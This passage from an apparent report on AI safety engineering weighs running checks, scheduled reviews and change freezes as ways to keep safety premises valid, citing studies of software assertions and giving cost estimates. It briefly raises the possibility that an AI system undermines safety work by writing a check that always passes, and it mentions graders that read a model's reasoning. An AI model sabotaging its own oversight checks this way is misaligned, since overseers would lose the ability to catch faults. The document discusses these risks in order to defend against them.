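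Safety teams can often make the same choice. Checking whether a planted string has reached a grader is an exact test that should almost never raise a false alarm. A change in the grader's average score is much noisier, so it is better suited to a weekly report than to an alarm that wakes an engineer.

The response to a failed check can also do damage, as it did on Ariane 5 and at Cloudflare. This risk is small if the check only keeps one environment out of training, because training can continue with the others. The risk is greater if the check shuts down an agent that customers rely on. In that case, the company could at first have the check only report failures, then let it stop the agent once engineers know how often it is wrong. Until then, a person would have to respond to each alarm.

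### When AI agents write both the change and the check

AI models already write most of the new code at Anthropic, and a company could easily have the same model write the checks. If the model misunderstands a premise, it may make the same mistake in both the code and the checks.

Even separate authors may be less independent than they seem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) studied 27 independently written versions of a program. Several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. Two agents running on the same model probably have even more in common than those programmers did.

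Suppose an agent misses 10 percent of the changes that break a premise, and a check written by another agent also misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of these changes get past both. If they miss the same changes, the check catches nothing the first agent missed, and 10 percent still get through.

Redwood Research expects AI systems to do well mainly in ways that training might check, and therefore to miss problems like the exposed chains of thought. Some systems might also try to undermine safety work, and could do so by writing a check that always passes.

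A company can reduce these risks by having a person write down the condition and choose the planted violations. It should also prevent the agent that makes a change from editing the check. But separating the check's author completely from the code can weaken the check. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The use of self checks and voting in software error detection*, had 24 programmers write checks for an aerospace program, first from its specification alone and then with access to the code. The checks based only on the specification were less effective than both kinds together. The author of a check should therefore be able to read the code but not change it. An agent can write much of the check, as long as somebody else tests it with violations that the agent has not seen.

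### Whether checks reduce faults

Researchers have studied assertions in ordinary software for decades and have generally found a small benefit. Casalnuovo and colleagues examined functions (short, named sections of code) in 69 popular C and C++ projects with about 35 million lines of code. After allowing for size and the number of developers, they found that functions with an assertion had about 8 percent lower odds of ever having contained a known bug. Further assertions made little difference overall, but in functions that many developers had worked on, each additional one was associated with about 5 percent fewer bugs. This is encouraging for safety premises, which often involve several teams.

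*Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects* (Kochhar and Lo, 2017) repeated part of the analysis on 185 Java projects. It linked the first assertion to 3.2 percent fewer bugs and each additional one to 1.3 percent fewer. *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (2021) looked for the same relationship in test code from two industrial telecommunications systems and found no clear benefit.

Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, studied two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically, and found fewer faults where there were more assertions. This is a correlation, and good engineers may write more assertions and fewer bugs. Chang reports in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* that the engineers who used assertions productively also tended to be well trained and experienced. The researchers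 doubted that managers could get the same results by making assertions compulsory.

Chang also describes a comparison of teams at Microsoft and IBM. The teams that wrote tests before the code had 60 to 90 percent fewer defects per line of code but took 15 to 35 percent longer. Managers had not assigned the teams at random, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

Experiments with known faults give a better idea of what a check can detect. In one, summarised by Casalnuovo and colleagues, researchers put faults into Java programs. The language's built-in error detection found 11 percent of them, and assertions found 53 percent of the ones it had missed. Detection also depends on how complete the assertions are. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012) compares random testing of a software library under its original, partial rules and under much fuller ones. The fuller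 rules exposed twice as many bugs, and the original rules would have caught none of the additional ones.

TrainCheck's results are the closest to the problem of silent erosion. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors and reproduced 20 of them. University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025) reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 within a single training step, while existing methods caught only two. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training software. The 20 errors were well documented and reproducible, so the tool might do worse on faults that nobody yet understands.

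The small effects in the studies of ordinary assertions probably underestimate the value of a safety check. Those studies average over many thousands of assertions, including routine tests for missing values, whereas a safety team would write a check for a premise it already knows is important. They also count only bugs that somebody found and fixed, which might never include an unmonitored route or a grader that reads the reasoning.

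However, the experiments with known faults may overstate how well checks work, because the researchers could define correct behaviour precisely. That is possible for the three directly testable premises in the table but not for the other five. None of these studies measured whether a check kept a safety argument sound, so a company would have to measure that itself by planting violations.

### What a check costs

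Redwood Research estimated that one person could, in a couple of weeks, build a process for catching faulty training environments, though it expected the process to be only somewhat reliable. It called its own account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. The table compares Redwood's estimate with estimates for other ways to find the same fault, using invented but plausible figures where nobody has published any.

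| Remedy | Person-weeks in the first year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 7 | Two weeks to build, then half a day a week to maintain |
| Staff read five attempts from each of 3,000 environments every quarter | 50 | Two minutes per attempt |
| Outside experts review the whole safety argument every quarter | 70 | The same effort as the review of Google DeepMind's safety case |
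| A one-month stop on changes | 110 | Fifty engineers lose half their working time |

Even if the check took five times as long to build as Redwood estimated, it would require 15 person-weeks, still less than any other option. But it would protect only one premise, while an outside review covers the whole argument. Ten such checks would require as much work as the quarterly reviews.

The stronger argument for a running check is speed. METR began its official review of Anthropic's pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published the result ten weeks later, on 28 October. A premise could have broken the day after METR examined it. A daily check would find such a failure within a day, but only if someone had written a check for that premise. However, the review exposed the training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought, which no existing check had revealed.

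### Choosing between a check, a review and a stop

A running check is the best choice for a premise that engineers can state exactly and that ordinary work could break at any time, especially if its failure would cause no visible malfunction. The company also needs to collect the check's data at a point that engineering changes cannot bypass, and to give someone time to maintain the check. If nobody will maintain it, a scheduled review is safer, because the company at least knows when someone last examined the premise.

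When a machine can test a premise only by proxy, the company needs both a running check and scheduled reviews. A bad result from the check should bring the next review forward, but a good result should not postpone it, because the premise may have failed in a way that the proxy does not measure.

Premises that need judgement require scheduled human review, and so does finding premises that nobody has written down. The interval should depend on how quickly the premise could fail and how long the company can tolerate being wrong. A government's reliance on a model may grow over several months, so a quarterly review might be enough. The share of safety research that models do without close supervision could change within weeks of a new release.

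Stopping changes makes sense when the company has discovered a fault but does not know how far it has spread, or when changes arrive faster than anyone can test them. The case is stronger when the damage would be hard to undo, as in training, where a model's behavior can carry over to later models. A stop is expensive and covers only the company's own work. Processors still age, customers still find new uses for the model, and suppliers still update their software.

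The company should therefore decide at the start what would end the stop. For faulty training environments, it could require that every environment pass the check and that the check reject a series of planted faults. If the check rejected all 30 of 30 planted faults, the company could be about 95 percent confident that the check misses fewer than one in ten faults of that kind.
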